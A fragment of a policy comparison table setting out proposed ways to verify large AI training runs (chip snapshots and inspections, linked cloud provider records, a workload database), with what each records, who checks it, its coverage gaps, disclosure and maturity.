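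| Snapshots and inspections | A full list of chips, and a transcript for each model | Firmware, inspectors and the records of chip sales | Exempt or unlisted chips; runs between H and 2H | Hashes and the properties of a run, if confidential checking works | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
| Linked provider records | Customer identities, job sizes and network traffic | Cloud providers and the central body | Developers' own data centres; parts trained almost independently; can combine unrelated models | Each customer's large jobs, under a code | Untested algorithm; much of the data exists |
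| Workload database | Every job, its purpose and, for a run's total, its checkpoints | The company's staff and the auditor | Unlisted chips and mislabelled jobs | Shares of compute to the public; details to the auditor | Proposal from November 2026; needs no new hardware |
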